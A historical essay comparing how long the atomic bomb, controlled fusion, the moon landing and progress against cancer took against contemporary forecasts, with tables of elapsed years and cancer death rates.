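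After those experiments, the errors were more mixed. Badash and colleagues found that nuclear physicists in 1939 tended to think any weapon would be a matter for the next generation, which was far too pessimistic. Frisch and Peierls were too optimistic in thinking that separating enough uranium might take only several months in the best case. The MAUD Committee was also too optimistic, but Compton's estimate for the reactor was about right. Unlike most of the physicists who thought a bomb was distant, the optimists had worked through the steps of building one.

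### How long the bomb took

| Start | Years to July 1945 |
|---|---|
| September 1933: Szilard thinks of the chain reaction | 11.8 |
| December 1938: Hahn and Strassmann find evidence of fission | 6.6 |
| March 1940: Frisch and Peierls describe a bomb | 5.3 |
| August 1942: the Army creates the Manhattan Project | 2.9 |

The end date causes no trouble here. Trinity left nobody who saw it in doubt, and using Hiroshima instead would add only three weeks.

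The best starting date for measuring the time from posing the goal to reaching it is 1940, when Frisch and Peierls named the material, the approximate amount needed and the effect. Szilard had a mechanism in 1933 but no material. The figure of 2.9 years leaves out the British work and the American committees, and covers only the stage when a government was already willing to spend almost anything. Like the Wrights' four years, it is also subject to survivorship bias, because it measures a team picked for having succeeded.

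Even the longest figure in the table is short compared with flight's 94 years, but it excludes more than thirty years of earlier research into radioactivity and the nucleus, very little of which was aimed at a weapon. Someone estimating in 1933 how long a bomb would take could have made a fair guess at the time needed to build the factories, but had no way of knowing that fission would be discovered five years later.

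## Controlled fusion

In May 1946, ten months after the Trinity test, the physicists George Thomson and Moses Blackman of Imperial College London applied for a patent on a fusion reactor. They planned to drive a large electric current through deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, in a ring-shaped tube. The current would heat the gas, and its magnetic field would hold the gas away from the walls. The British government kept the application secret, so few people knew that anyone had proposed a fusion reactor. But physicists in Cambridge had fused deuterium nuclei in 1934 and published the result, and by the end of that decade scientists understood that fusion powers the stars.

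### What a reactor has to achieve

Atomic nuclei repel one another, so they fuse only when they collide at very high speed, which requires extremely hot fuel. At such temperatures the fuel is a plasma, a gas in which the electrons have separated from the nuclei. The easiest fuel to burn is a mixture of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and tritium, a heavier one. Each reaction produces a helium nucleus, which carries a fifth of the energy and can heat the surrounding fuel, and a neutron, which escapes with the rest.

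In 1955 John Lawson, an engineer at the British atomic laboratory at Harwell, worked out what a useful reactor would need. *Progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2021) reconstructs his reasoning. He compared the heat the fuel gets from its own reactions with the energy it radiates away. Both grow with the square of the density, so the balance between them depends only on temperature. Below about 50 million °C, a deuterium–tritium plasma radiates energy faster than the helium nuclei produced by fusion can replace it.

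Real fuel also leaks heat. Its confinement time is how long it would take to lose as much heat as it holds. Denser fuel reacts faster, and better-confined fuel has longer to react, so density multiplied by confinement time must also reach a minimum value. A designer can halve one by doubling the other, but increasing either can't make up for fuel that is too cold. The Lawson criterion, as physicists usually use the term, is the combination of temperature, density and confinement time at which the fuel keeps itself hot without outside heating, a state called ignition.

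Multiplying the three quantities gives the triple product, a rough measure of progress. In the ideal case, ignition takes a triple product of at least 2.9 × 10²¹ keV seconds per cubic metre. (A keV, or kiloelectronvolt, corresponds to about 11.6 million °C.) The two main approaches are magnetic machines, which hold a thin plasma for a relatively long time, and laser machines, which crush a pellet of fuel to an enormous density for an instant. *Continuing progress toward fusion energy breakeven and gain* (Wurzel and Hsu, 2025) includes data from one magnetic machine that confined its heat for about a quarter of a second. The best-documented laser shot lasted less than a ten-billionth of a second, but its fuel was roughly 200 billion times denser.

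People use several definitions of "net energy", and they are far apart. Scientific gain is the fusion energy released divided by the heating energy delivered to the fuel. It ignores the electricity that the lasers or heaters waste. Engineering gain is the electricity a plant sends to the grid divided by the electricity it uses to run itself. Wurzel and Hsu connect the two with a formula:

engineering gain = 0.4 × *E* × (scientific gain + 1) − 1

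Here *E* is the share of the electricity that reaches the fuel as heat, and 0.4 is a typical efficiency for turning heat into electricity with steam. Magnetic machines have an *E* of about 0.7, so a plant would need a scientific gain of about 2.6 to power itself. With lasers, *E* might be 0.1, which would raise the required gain to 24. Wurzel and Hsu estimate that a magnetic plant needs a gain of about 20, and a laser plant about 100, to have enough electricity left to sell.

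### From Bhabha's forecast to the tokamak

In March 1951 Argentina's president, Juan Perón, announced that a scientist working for him had achieved controlled fusion. The claim was false, but it prompted the Princeton astronomer Lyman Spitzer to think about how to confine a plasma. Within months the US government was funding his design, the stellarator, which used external magnetic coils. The Soviet Union began a programme the same year, and British physicists were already experimenting with rings like Thomson and Blackman's, so 1951 is a reasonable start date for the programme.

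In August 1955, the physicist Homi Bhabha, presiding over a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that someone would find a way to control fusion within two decades. This looked cautious compared with the record of fission. A Soviet plant began supplying fission electricity in 1954, nine years after the first atomic bomb. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, so a forecaster who expected the same gap for fusion would have predicted fusion electricity by the early 1960s.

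In January 1958, Bhabha's forecast seemed too pessimistic. ZETA, a large ring-shaped machine at Harwell, was producing neutrons, as fusing deuterium should. Harwell's director, John Cockcroft, told reporters he was 90 percent certain that the neutrons came from fusion in the hot plasma. By May, his staff had found that the neutrons carried more energy in one direction than in the other. Instabilities had accelerated a few nuclei, which produced the neutrons when they hit others. Most of the plasma was far too cold to produce them. Wurzel and Hsu put its temperature at about 1 million °C.

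ZETA had trouble confining its plasma because a plasma carrying a current tends to buckle. Where the column bends, the magnetic field is stronger on the inside of the bend and pushes the column further out, until the plasma hits the wall. Stellarators leaked heat for other reasons. The triple product of Princeton's Model C stellarator in 1969 was only about a ninth of ZETA's in 1957.

Soviet physicists made the breakthrough with the tokamak, which adds a much stronger field running the long way round the ring to stiffen the plasma against buckling. In August 1968 Lev Artsimovich reported that the electrons in a tokamak called T-3 had reached about 10 million °C. Western physicists remembered ZETA and doubted him, so in 1969 a British team took its own laser equipment to Moscow and confirmed the result. T-3's triple product was about 22 times ZETA's, and laboratories around the world switched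 to tokamaks.

Progress was then fast for a quarter of a century. Between T-3 and a shot in February 1995 on the Tokamak Fusion Test Reactor (TFTR) at Princeton, the record triple product for tokamaks rose about 40,000-fold, doubling every 1.7 years on average. But TFTR's record shot had a scientific gain of only 0.16, partly because its fuel was hotter than the range in which a high triple product produces the most gain. TFTR's best gain was 0.28, in 1994. In October 1997 the Joint European Torus (JET), in England, produced 16 megawatts of fusion power from 26 megawatts of heating. No magnetic machine has since beaten its gain of about 0.63.

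### How instabilities kept adding work

Many early designers hoped that heat would leak out of a plasma slowly, through collisions between its particles. Once tokamaks had brought the large-scale buckling under control, physicists found that small-scale turbulence carried heat out much faster than collisions did. In the early 1980s they also found that confinement worsened as they heated the plasma more. In 1982 a German team accidentally discovered a state in which turbulence at the plasma's edge dropped and confinement roughly doubled. However, this state also caused bursts of heat from the edge that can damage the wall.

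A tokamak can also lose its current within milliseconds and dump its energy on the surrounding structure. Physicists call this a disruption, and designers are still working on the problem. The American company Commonwealth Fusion Systems (2026) announced five papers on the physics of its planned power plant, including one about disruptions.

Theory was not good enough to predict these effects, so researchers measured how small plasmas behaved and extrapolated to larger ones. They could check the extrapolation only by building the larger machine. The Wrights tested up to 200 wings in a single autumn, whereas TFTR won approval in 1976, made its first plasma in 1982 and did not burn a deuterium–tritium mixture until December 1993. Fusion was science-limited (held up by missing knowledge) for longer than its early forecasters realised, and the missing knowledge was about plasmas rather than nuclei.

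### The laser shot of December 2022

Laser fusion passed a scientific gain of one before magnetic fusion did. The National Ignition Facility (NIF), at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California, fires 192 laser beams into a small metal can that holds a capsule of fuel. The walls of the can give off X-rays, which blast away the outside of the capsule and drive the rest inwards. The US government built NIF mainly to study nuclear weapons without exploding them.

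A gain above one had been NIF's goal since 2009, according to AIP's *A look back at over a decade of inertial confinement fusion experiments* (2026). Its managers aimed to reach it by 2012, but in 2013 the best shots released fusion energy equal to only about 1 percent of the laser energy. Instabilities were again part of the problem. Small flaws in a capsule grow as it implodes and mix shell material into the fuel, which cools it. Better capsules and laser pulses raised the gain to about 0.7 in August 2021. A shot on 5 December 2022 produced 3.15 megajoules (MJ) of fusion energy from 2.05 MJ of laser light, a gain of 1.5.

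A shot in April 2025 set a new record, producing 8.6 MJ from 2.08 MJ, a gain of 4.13 (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, 2026). Its capsule had a new kind of shell. Earlier shells contained a layer of tungsten with sharp edges, which encouraged mixing in simulations. The new design fades the tungsten in and out gradually, and produced up to 2.2 times as many neutrons as the closest comparable shot with the old one, according to a Russian news report of November 2026, *Учёные увеличили выход термоядерной реакции на установке NIF в 2,2 раза* (2026). The same report still gives 8.6 MJ as the record. The eleventh shot with a gain above one, in June 2026, produced 7.9 MJ (Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, *Achieving Fusion Ignition*).

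None of these shots came close to producing net electricity. NIF's lasers need about 300 MJ of electricity for each two-megajoule shot, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). The 2022 shot therefore released about 1 percent as much energy as the lasers drew, and the 2025 record about 3 percent. In Wurzel and Hsu's formula, a plant with lasers this inefficient would need a gain of about 365 just to power itself. This is a harsh test because NIF was not designed to be efficient, as a speaker at the 2022 announcement pointed out (Rev transcript, 2022). More efficient lasers would greatly reduce the required gain, but even the gain of 100 that Wurzel and Hsu suggest is about 24 times the record.

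### Was fusion starved of money?

Fusion researchers often reply that they never received the money their forecasts assumed. Their main evidence is a plan that the US Energy Research and Development Administration published in 1976, with five levels of spending. Under the plan, the highest level would produce a demonstration power plant by about 1990, the middle one by 1998 and the second lowest by 2005. With spending roughly flat at the lowest level, practical fusion power might never arrive.

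The United States did not pay for any of the faster schedules. Congress passed a law in 1980 calling for a demonstration plant around the end of the century but did not provide the money. In 1986 Livermore finished a magnetic fusion machine that cost more than $300 million, and the government shut it down before anyone ran an experiment on it. Congress cut the fusion budget by about a third in 1996, and TFTR closed the next year. By then, inflation-adjusted spending was well below even the plan's flat level.

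The plan's one testable warning came true, in the sense that the country spent too little and got no power plant. But that does not show that the faster schedules would have worked. They were inside-view estimates by the people who would have run the programme, and nobody can check them because they were never funded. Bhabha's two decades had also ended in 1975, before the plan existed.

The machines that were built are better evidence. The government paid for TFTR, whose designers hoped to reach a scientific gain of about one, but it fell short by a factor of more than three. NIF cost about $3.5 billion and missed its 2012 target by ten years because the capsules imploded less cleanly than simulations had predicted. In both cases, researchers had the machine they had asked for, but the plasma behaved worse than they expected.

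Money probably explains more of the delay after 1997. Physicists knew by then that a larger tokamak should do better, but no government built one on its own. Refurbishment money for NIF also came late, and Brunton (2026), in *National Ignition Facility Update*, blames the delay for damage to the optics that temporarily limited the laser to 1.9 MJ. With steady spending at the levels of the 1976 plan, a tokamak might well have passed a gain of one a decade or two ago. A power plant by 1998 seems much less likely, because it would also have needed walls that survive years of neutron bombardment and a way to breed tritium from lithium. Engineers still have to prove both at full scale.

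The Manhattan Project is a poor guide to what a larger budget would have done for fusion, because most of its money came after physicists knew the main facts about fission. In 1976, fusion researchers did not yet know how a large, strongly heated plasma would lose heat.

### ITER, SPARC and the private companies in 2026

Governments put most of their hopes for magnetic fusion in ITER, a giant tokamak that seven partners, including the European Union, the United States and China, are building in southern France. It aims for a gain of 10 and will not generate electricity. When the partners signed their agreement in 2006, they expected a first plasma in 2016. Under the schedule the ITER Organization announced in 2024, the machine will start burning deuterium and tritium in 2039. Lack of money, faulty components and the difficulty of fitting together parts from many countries have all contributed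 to the delay.

SPARC, a much smaller tokamak that Commonwealth Fusion Systems is building in Massachusetts, will probably try first. Its magnets use superconductors that did not exist in 1976 and are stronger as a result, which allows a smaller machine. The company originally aimed to run SPARC in 2025. In May 2026 the company planned to start it in 2027, according to a news story copied in Brothers Judd Blog's *THE FUTURE ALWAYS HAPPENS FASTER THAN YOU EXPECT* (2026). In July the company's chief executive said SPARC was about 80 percent complete and gave no new date, according to POWER's *Commonwealth Fusion Systems Raises Another $1 Billion*.

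SPARC's target is a scientific gain above one, so both articles are wrong to describe it as producing more energy than the machine consumes, if they mean electricity. At a gain of 2, SPARC's original stated mission, a tokamak with typical efficiencies could not power itself even with a turbine. The company plans to generate electricity at a later plant, ARC, which it says will deliver 400 megawatts to the grid in the early 2030s. In *Why CFS is confident we’ll demonstrate net fusion energy*, a post on the company's blog, Shankland (2026) says that only one machine has reached net fusion energy and that SPARC will be next.

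Commonwealth has raised $4 billion, which POWER reports is about 30 percent of all the capital raised by the fusion industry, so the total is around $13 billion. More than 50 companies are trying. Some are at an early stage:

- Inertia Enterprises (2026), which has raised $450 million, is working with Livermore to turn NIF's method into a power plant.
- Pacific Fusion broke ground on a research site in New Mexico in August 2026, according to NNSA (2026), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons.
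- General Fusion, in Canada, heated the electrons in a plasma to 0.72 keV by crushing it with a lithium shell, according to OKDIARIO's *A Canadian fusion machine just tripled its plasma temperature to 8.4 million°C*. T-3's electrons were hotter than that in 1969, though the Canadian method is different.

If SPARC works soon after it starts, supporters of the funding argument will have a good case that money was the obstacle. But better superconductors arrived along with the money, so they could also explain the success.

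### Two finish lines

| Start | Years to scientific gain above one (December 2022) | Years without a power plant (to December 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| 1934: physicists fuse deuterium in a laboratory | 88 | 92 |
| 1946: Thomson and Blackman apply for a patent | 76 | 80 |
| 1951: national programmes begin | 71 | 75 |
| 1972: Livermore physicists publish a laser fusion design | 50 | 54 |

1946 is the best starting date for measuring the time from posing the goal to reaching it, because the patent described a device and its purpose. Counting from then, scientific gain took 76 years, and a power plant, which has still not been achieved, will take at least 80. However, the gain was achieved with lasers, which did not exist when Thomson and Blackman proposed their magnetic machine. Magnetic fusion has still not reached a scientific gain of one, so their approach has achieved neither goal.

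Wurzel and Hsu proposed a milestone between the two, which they called fusion's "Kitty Hawk moment". A machine reaches it by releasing at least as much fusion energy as it draws in electricity from the grid. NIF's best shot would have to release about 35 times more energy to reach it.

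## The moon landing

The basic physics of a trip to the moon was in print by 1903, the year the Wright brothers flew. Isaac Newton had published the laws of motion and gravity in 1687, and in May 1903 the Russian schoolteacher Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for how fast a rocket can go. Rocket engineers could therefore calculate from the start what their machine had to do, while fusion researchers had to learn how a plasma behaves as they worked. Building a rocket that could carry people to the moon still took 66 years.

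### Why one rocket is not enough

A rocket moves forward by throwing exhaust backwards. Tsiolkovsky's equation gives the speed it gains:

gain in speed = exhaust speed × ln(starting mass ÷ final mass)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, which grows very slowly, so each extra tonne of fuel adds less speed than the one before.

To set off for the moon, a rocket has to gain about 12.5 kilometres per second, including what it loses to gravity and air resistance on the way up. The hydrogen engines on the upper stages of NASA's moon rocket had an exhaust speed of about 4.1 kilometres per second. A single-stage rocket with those engines would have less than 5 percent of its starting mass left after gaining that much speed. Tanks and engines alone made up about 8 percent of a large hydrogen stage, so such a rocket could not have reached the moon even without a payload.

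Staging avoids this problem by dropping empty tanks on the way. Suppose two rockets, one on top of the other, each supply half the speed. The first burns its fuel and has 22 percent of the starting mass left. It drops its tanks and engines, which leaves 14 percent, and the second rocket repeats the process. The crew and their spacecraft can then weigh 14 percent of 14 percent, or about 2 percent of the mass at launch. The figure was about 1.5 percent for NASA's Saturn V, which had three stages and burned a less efficient fuel in the first.

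### From the equation to orbit

The American physicist Robert Goddard patented a multistage rocket in 1914. In *A Method of Reaching Extreme Altitudes* (1919), he calculated how large a rocket would have to be to carry flash powder to the moon, where astronomers could see it go off. The *New York Times* claimed in a January 1920 editorial that a rocket would have nothing to push against in space and that Goddard lacked a high-school knowledge of physics. The newspaper printed a correction on 17 July 1969, while three astronauts were flying to the moon. Goddard flew the first liquid-fuelled rocket in 1926. It rose 41 feet, about a third of the distance Orville Wright covered on his first flight.

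Hermann Oberth, a physicist from Transylvania, argued in a 1923 German book that engineers could build rockets to carry people into space, and that doing so might become worthwhile within a few decades. This was a much better forecast than Cayley's or Newcomb's. The book inspired amateur rocket clubs in Germany, and one of their members, Wernher von Braun, later designed the V-2 missile for the German army. The V-2 first flew successfully in October 1942, and one reached space in a 1944 test.

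After the war, von Braun and more than a hundred of his colleagues went to work for the United States, while the Soviet Union took other German engineers. Both countries then built much larger missiles to carry nuclear bombs. One of the Soviet missiles launched Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, and a version of it put Yuri Gagarin into orbit in April 1961. Armies had paid for most of the early development of rockets, and none of that money appears in the cost of the moon landing.

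### What Kennedy knew in May 1961

Kennedy chose the moon because his advisers thought the United States could get there first. In April 1961 he asked for a space programme that promised "dramatic results in which we could win", according to The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?*. NASA could answer quickly because it had considered plans for a landing since 1959. Von Braun replied that a landing would need a rocket about ten times as powerful as any the Soviets had, so their lead would give them little advantage. He thought a crash programme could succeed in 1967 or 1968, a year or two before the actual landing in 1969.

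Apollo is an unusual case to take a base rate from, since the moon landing was chosen from a list of goals because it looked achievable within ten years. Cayley did not choose flight that way, and neither did the people who first proposed fusion reactors choose fusion that way.

When Kennedy announced the goal on 25 May, American astronauts had spent 15 minutes in space, all on one flight three weeks earlier. Engineers knew how to calculate a path to the moon and had begun work on the large engine that would power the Saturn V's first stage. They did not know whether people could work in space for two weeks, or whether two spacecraft could meet there. Some scientists worried that astronauts would sink into the moon's surface as if into quicksand, according to *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026). Astronomers had also warned that fast-moving space dust might damage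 a spacecraft on a long flight, according to Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo*.

NASA could investigate each of these worries separately, before it had a moon rocket. It launched 21 robotic missions to the moon in seven years, and put three Pegasus satellites into orbit with huge wings to count dust impacts. According to American Spacecraft's *Searching for Order*, by the end of 1965 the dust had proved less dangerous than some people had feared, photographs of the moon's surface looked reassuring, and astronauts had spent two weeks in orbit and steered one spacecraft to meet another. A robotic lander touched down safely on the moon in June 1966. Fusion researchers, by contrast, often had to build the next big machine to answer their questions.

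### Lunar-orbit rendezvous

NASA could not settle the design of its spacecraft until it had chosen a route. The Planetary Society's *John Houbolt and the Lunar Orbit Rendezvous* describes three options. With direct ascent, one rocket would launch a large craft that landed on the moon and flew home. Earth-orbit rendezvous would also land a large craft, but astronauts or ground controllers would first assemble it in Earth orbit from several launches. With lunar-orbit rendezvous, the main craft would stay in orbit around the moon while a small lander took part of the crew down and back.

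Lunar-orbit rendezvous saved a lot of weight because the heat shield and the fuel for the journey home stayed in lunar orbit. John Houbolt, a NASA engineer who campaigned for the idea, wrote in October 1961 that its main advantage was a "marked reduction in escape weight required", meaning the mass that has to leave Earth for the moon (quoted in Alessi, *Do we want to get to the Moon or not?*). One Saturn V could launch the whole mission, whereas direct ascent would have needed a much larger rocket that NASA never built.

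The drawback was that astronauts who failed to meet the main craft would be stranded at the moon, and in 1961 nobody had brought two spacecraft together. Houbolt's colleagues remembered the difficulty differently. In *Enchanted Rendezvous*, a NASA history of the decision, one recalls a reluctance to believe the manoeuvre was easy, and says a layman would have thought it impossible in the twentieth century. Another says, "We didn't think it was very complicated." NASA chose lunar-orbit rendezvous in July 1962, and astronauts carried out the first rendezvous, in Earth orbit, less than three and a half years later.

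NASA saved more time by testing all the stages of the Saturn V together. Von Braun's engineers had wanted to fly the first stage alone and add the others on later flights. In 1963 George Mueller, the new head of human spaceflight, insisted that the first test flight use the complete rocket. That flight succeeded in November 1967, and Apollo 11 launched on the sixth Saturn V. The time saved mattered because a fire during a ground test had killed three astronauts in January 1967, and NASA did not fly another crew for 21 months. Apollo 11 landed on 20 July 1969 and its crew returned four days later, five months before Kennedy's deadline.

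### What Apollo cost

The Planetary Society puts the cost of Apollo at $25.8 billion, or about $309 billion in 2025 dollars. Of this, $20.6 billion went directly on the project and the rest on facilities, salaries and overheads. NASA's first estimate was about $20 billion, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, so the overrun was between almost nothing and 30 percent, depending on what the estimate included. The Manhattan Project cost about 15 times its original estimate of $148 million, according to figures in the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. NASA's estimate was probably closer because its engineers knew much more at the start than the Manhattan Project's did.

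Apollo peaked at 2.2 percent of federal spending in 1966, according to the Congressional Research Service. This was 0.4 percent of the economy, the same share as the Manhattan Project at its peak. People often say that Apollo took 4 or 5 percent of the federal budget, but that was the share for all of NASA at its peak in the mid-1960s.

NASA and its contractors together employed more than three times as many people as the Manhattan Project did at its peak. NASA had 36,000 staff by 1966, and its contractors had 376,700 people on the work in 1965, as American Spacecraft reports.

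Spending also peaked early, three years before the landing, while engineers were still solving the hardest problems. The Planetary Society argues that few NASA programmes since have had money when they needed it, and that most have missed their original schedules as a result.

### The Soviet attempt

The Soviet Union tried to land a cosmonaut on the moon in the same years and failed. Its government did not formally approve the project until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech, and spent much less than the United States. Sergei Korolev, who had launched Sputnik and Gagarin, led the work until he died in January 1966. He had quarrelled over fuels with the country's leading engine designer, who refused to build large engines for him. Korolev's moon rocket, the N1, therefore used 30 smaller engines in its first stage, while the Saturn V used five.

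NASA fired complete first stages on the ground before it flew them. The Soviet engineers never did this with the N1, so they had to find its faults in flight:

| N1 launch | What happened |
|---|---|
| 21 February 1969 | A fire led the control system to shut down the engines after about a minute |
| 3 July 1969 | The rocket fell back and destroyed its launch pad |
| 26 June 1971 | The rocket rolled out of control and broke up |
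| 23 November 1972 | The first stage exploded shortly before it was due to finish its burn |

The second failure came 17 days before Apollo 11 landed. The government stopped the programme in 1974 and did not admit it had existed until the late 1980s.

The Soviet project started later than Apollo and had less money, so it was not an exact repeat. Any country willing to spend as much as the United States would quite possibly have succeeded. But a forecaster in May 1961 could not have known which government would keep paying, and might reasonably have bet on the Soviets, who had launched the first satellite and the first person. Only one of the two countries that made a serious attempt succeeded, so Apollo's eight years are the winner's time, not the typical result of an attempt.

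### Going back

Astronauts last walked on the moon in December 1972. In July 1989, on the twentieth anniversary of Apollo 11, President George H. W. Bush proposed sending astronauts back to stay and then on to Mars. Cost estimates reached about $500 billion, and Congress provided almost none of it. In January 2004 his son, President George W. Bush, set a goal of returning by 2020. A review in 2009 found that the budget was too small for the plan, and the Obama administration moved to cancel it the next year.

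The current programme, Artemis, dates from a presidential directive of December 2017. In 2019 the government set a 2024 target for landing. Four astronauts flew around the moon in April 2026 without landing. NASA (2026) now plans to practise docking with landers in Earth orbit in 2027 and to land a crew in 2028 on Artemis IV. SpaceX and Blue Origin are building rival landers, and NASA has not yet chosen between them.

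The 2028 date looks doubtful. SpaceX's lander, a version of its Starship rocket, has to refuel in Earth orbit before it can go to the moon. By the end of October 2026, Starship had made one orbital flight, which ended early because an engine failed, and had not yet demonstrated refuelling in space (*NASA ускоряет высадку на Луну, чтобы успеть до конца президентского срока Трампа*, 2026). NASA's safety advisers think refuelling it for one landing would take about 22 launches, while SpaceX's founder, Elon Musk, expects six to eight (РБК-Україна, *Битва Маска і Безоса*). In November, NASA's inspector general warned that the spacesuits might also be late, even though the company making them had simplified the design to save time (72news.ru, *НАСА предупредило о риске переноса высадки астронавтов на Луну*, 2026).

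Much of the difference between Artemis and Apollo is money. Dreier calculates that Artemis has received about $6 billion a year since 2017, while Apollo received $42 billion at its peak, both adjusted for inflation. Some of the Artemis money also went on equipment that will probably never fly, including the cancelled hardware described in *NASA's canceled Artemis hardware contracts reached $5.9 billion, audit finds* (Dinner, 2026).

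Artemis is also harder than Apollo in some ways, because NASA wants to land near the moon's south pole and eventually build a base there. But the first landing needs no new science, and engineers have known since 1969 that people can reach the moon and come back. Even so, 37 years have passed since the first President Bush proposed a return. Artemis is nine years old, already longer than Apollo took from Kennedy's speech to the landing.

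### Eight years or sixty-six

| Start | Years to July 1969 |
|---|---|
| 1903: Tsiolkovsky publishes the rocket equation | 66 |
| 1919: Goddard describes a rocket that could hit the moon | 50 |
| 1923: Oberth argues that rockets could carry people into space | 46 |
| 1942: the V-2 flies | 27 |
| 1957: the Soviet Union launches Sputnik | 12 |
| 1961: Kennedy sets the goal | 8 |

The moon landing came eight years after Kennedy posed the goal in his speech. By the time he spoke, 58 years had passed since the technical opening, and rockets had already put a man into orbit. For flight, the goal was posed and the technical opening came in the same year, 1809, so a fairer comparison with flight's 94 years starts with Goddard or Oberth, which gives about half a century.

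The eight-year figure became the famous one. It made Apollo a model for the War on Cancer and led the economist Richard Nelson to ask why a country that could reach the moon could not solve the problems of its poorest neighbourhoods.

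## The War on Cancer

On 9 December 1969, less than five months after Apollo 11 returned, the *Washington Post* carried a full-page advertisement headlined "Mr. Nixon: You can cure cancer", as KFF Health News recounts in *The War on Cancer at 50*. In it, the Citizens Committee for the Conquest of Cancer complained that the country had spent 21 times as much on space research as on cancer research the year before, and claimed that drugs could already cure 4 of about 200 types of cancer. The committee quoted Sidney Farber, a former president of the American Cancer Society, who believed that "we are so close to a cure for cancer" and that only the will, money and planning that had put a man on the moon were missing. It suggested conquering cancer by the country's 200th birthday, in July 1976, and hoped the disease would by then be as rare in America as smallpox, diphtheria and polio.

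Mary Lasker, a philanthropist who had lobbied for medical research for decades, founded the committee. She recalled in Columbia University's oral history *Mary Lasker* that she paid for the advertisement herself. She and Farber had long been hopeful. Farber's testimony helped persuade Congress to put $3 million into cancer drugs in 1954, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Cancer Wars*, and three years later the National Cancer Institute (NCI) was spending almost half its budget on testing chemicals. Kenneth Endicott, the programme's first director, predicted that "the complete cure" was almost sure to follow. By the 1980s, scientists had found about thirty useful drugs, but no general cure.

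### What Congress promised

Nixon made the same comparison in his State of the Union message of January 1971. He proposed an extra $100 million and called for the kind of "concentrated effort" that had split the atom and landed men on the moon, as Lasker recounts in the Columbia University interviews.

Some early bills were as ambitious as the advertisement. According to the U.S. Senate hearings in *Conquest of cancer act, 1971* (1971), one bill would have set up a national authority "to conquer cancer at the earliest possible date". A House bill that Congress considered that October still aimed to strengthen the government's research institutes "in order to conquer cancer".

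*The National Cancer Act of 1971*, which Nixon signed on 23 December, dropped those words. Congress gave the Act's purpose as "to advance the national effort against cancer" and found only that new scientific leads "may significantly advance the time when more adequate preventive and therapeutic capabilities are available". The Act contains no promise of a cure and no date. It authorised 15 new research centres and up to $1.59 billion over three years, about 6 percent of Apollo's total cost. It also created a three-member panel to report any delays directly to the president.

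The public deadline was pushed back instead. About twenty years later, in a statement reproduced by the Cancer History Project, Nixon wrote that conquering cancer could be the greatest victory of all "before the century ends".

### Why "a cure for cancer" is many goals

Unlike Apollo and the Manhattan Project, the War on Cancer began without the basic science. In 1971 nobody knew what turned a normal cell into a cancerous one, and many researchers suspected viruses.

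In 1976 a group led by Michael Bishop and Harold Varmus in San Francisco showed that a cancer-causing gene in a chicken virus was a copy of a gene that healthy chickens carry. Such genes normally help to control cell growth, but some mutations turn them into oncogenes, which drive cells to multiply. In 1982 several teams identified such a mutated gene in a human bladder cancer. Other genes, called tumour suppressors, restrain growth, and a cell can become cancerous when it loses them. In 1971 Alfred Knudson had inferred from the ages at which children developed a rare eye cancer that two such losses could start a tumour, and researchers isolated the gene responsible in 1986.

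Most tumours need several of these changes, and the combination differs between organs, between patients and even between cells in the same tumour. A drug that blocks one faulty protein therefore does nothing for a cancer that depends on another, and even where it works, it may leave resistant cells behind. The Citizens Committee had counted about 200 types of cancer, so its single goal amounted to at least 200 separate ones. As with fusion, gaps in scientific knowledge limited progress more than the campaigners realised.

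### Three cancers that doctors learned to treat

Doctors have reached some of the goals on that list. Farber produced temporary remissions in children with acute leukaemia in 1948. At St. Jude Children's Research Hospital in Memphis, Donald Pinkel combined several drugs and added treatment of the brain and spinal cord, where leukaemia cells escaped the drugs. A trial he began in 1967 cured about half of the children. Today about 90 percent of children with the most common form survive at least five years. Pinkel's treatment was the decisive step and came before the National Cancer Act, so only later improvements can be credited to the Act.

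Testicular cancer that had spread was usually fatal in 1971. In 1974 Lawrence Einhorn of Indiana University began giving patients cisplatin, a platinum compound, with two older drugs. He reported in 1977 that the drugs alone had cleared all visible cancer in about 70 percent of his first 47 patients. The discovery of cisplatin began by accident in the 1960s, when the biophysicist Barnett Rosenberg was testing how electric fields affect bacteria and found that platinum from his electrodes had stopped the cells dividing.

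An effective treatment for chronic myeloid leukaemia took longer and came from working out the disease's cause. In 1960 two scientists in Philadelphia noticed an abnormally small chromosome in patients' cells. In 1973 Janet Rowley showed that two chromosomes had swapped pieces, and in the 1980s others found that the swap fuses two genes, which then make an overactive enzyme. Imatinib, a pill that blocks the enzyme, entered human trials in 1998 and won US approval in 2001, 41 years after the discovery of the abnormal chromosome and about 30 years after the Act. Many patients now have a nearly normal life expectancy, but most have to keep taking a drug, so they are not quite cured.

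### Deaths and survival since 1970

Cancer killed about 318,000 Americans in the year before the advertisement and 613,352 in 2023. Comparing these totals makes medicine's record look worse than it was, because the population has grown and aged, and cancer mostly kills older people. The table therefore gives age-adjusted deaths per 100,000 people, which show what the death rate would be if the mix of ages had stayed the same. The figures up to 2006 come from Jemal, Ward and Thun's *Declining Death Rates Reflect Progress against Cancer* (2010), and the latest from Siegel, Kratzer and colleagues' *Cancer statistics, 2026* (2026), the American Cancer Society's annual report.

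| Year | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 249.3 | 163.0 |
| Peak (1990 for men, 1991 for women) | 279.8 | 175.3 |
| 2006 | 221.1 | 153.7 |
| 2019–2023 average | 171.5 | 126.3 |

The rate therefore rose for about twenty years after the campaign began and has fallen since. According to the American Cancer Society's *ACS Annual Statistics Report* (2026), the rate for both sexes together was 141.4 in 2023, the latest year covered, which is 34 percent below the 1991 peak. It is a little under 30 percent below the 1970 rate.

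The survival figures look better. The five-year relative survival rate rose from 49 percent for people diagnosed in 1975–1977 to 70 percent for those diagnosed in 2015–2021. Relative survival compares patients with similar people in the general population to exclude deaths from other causes.

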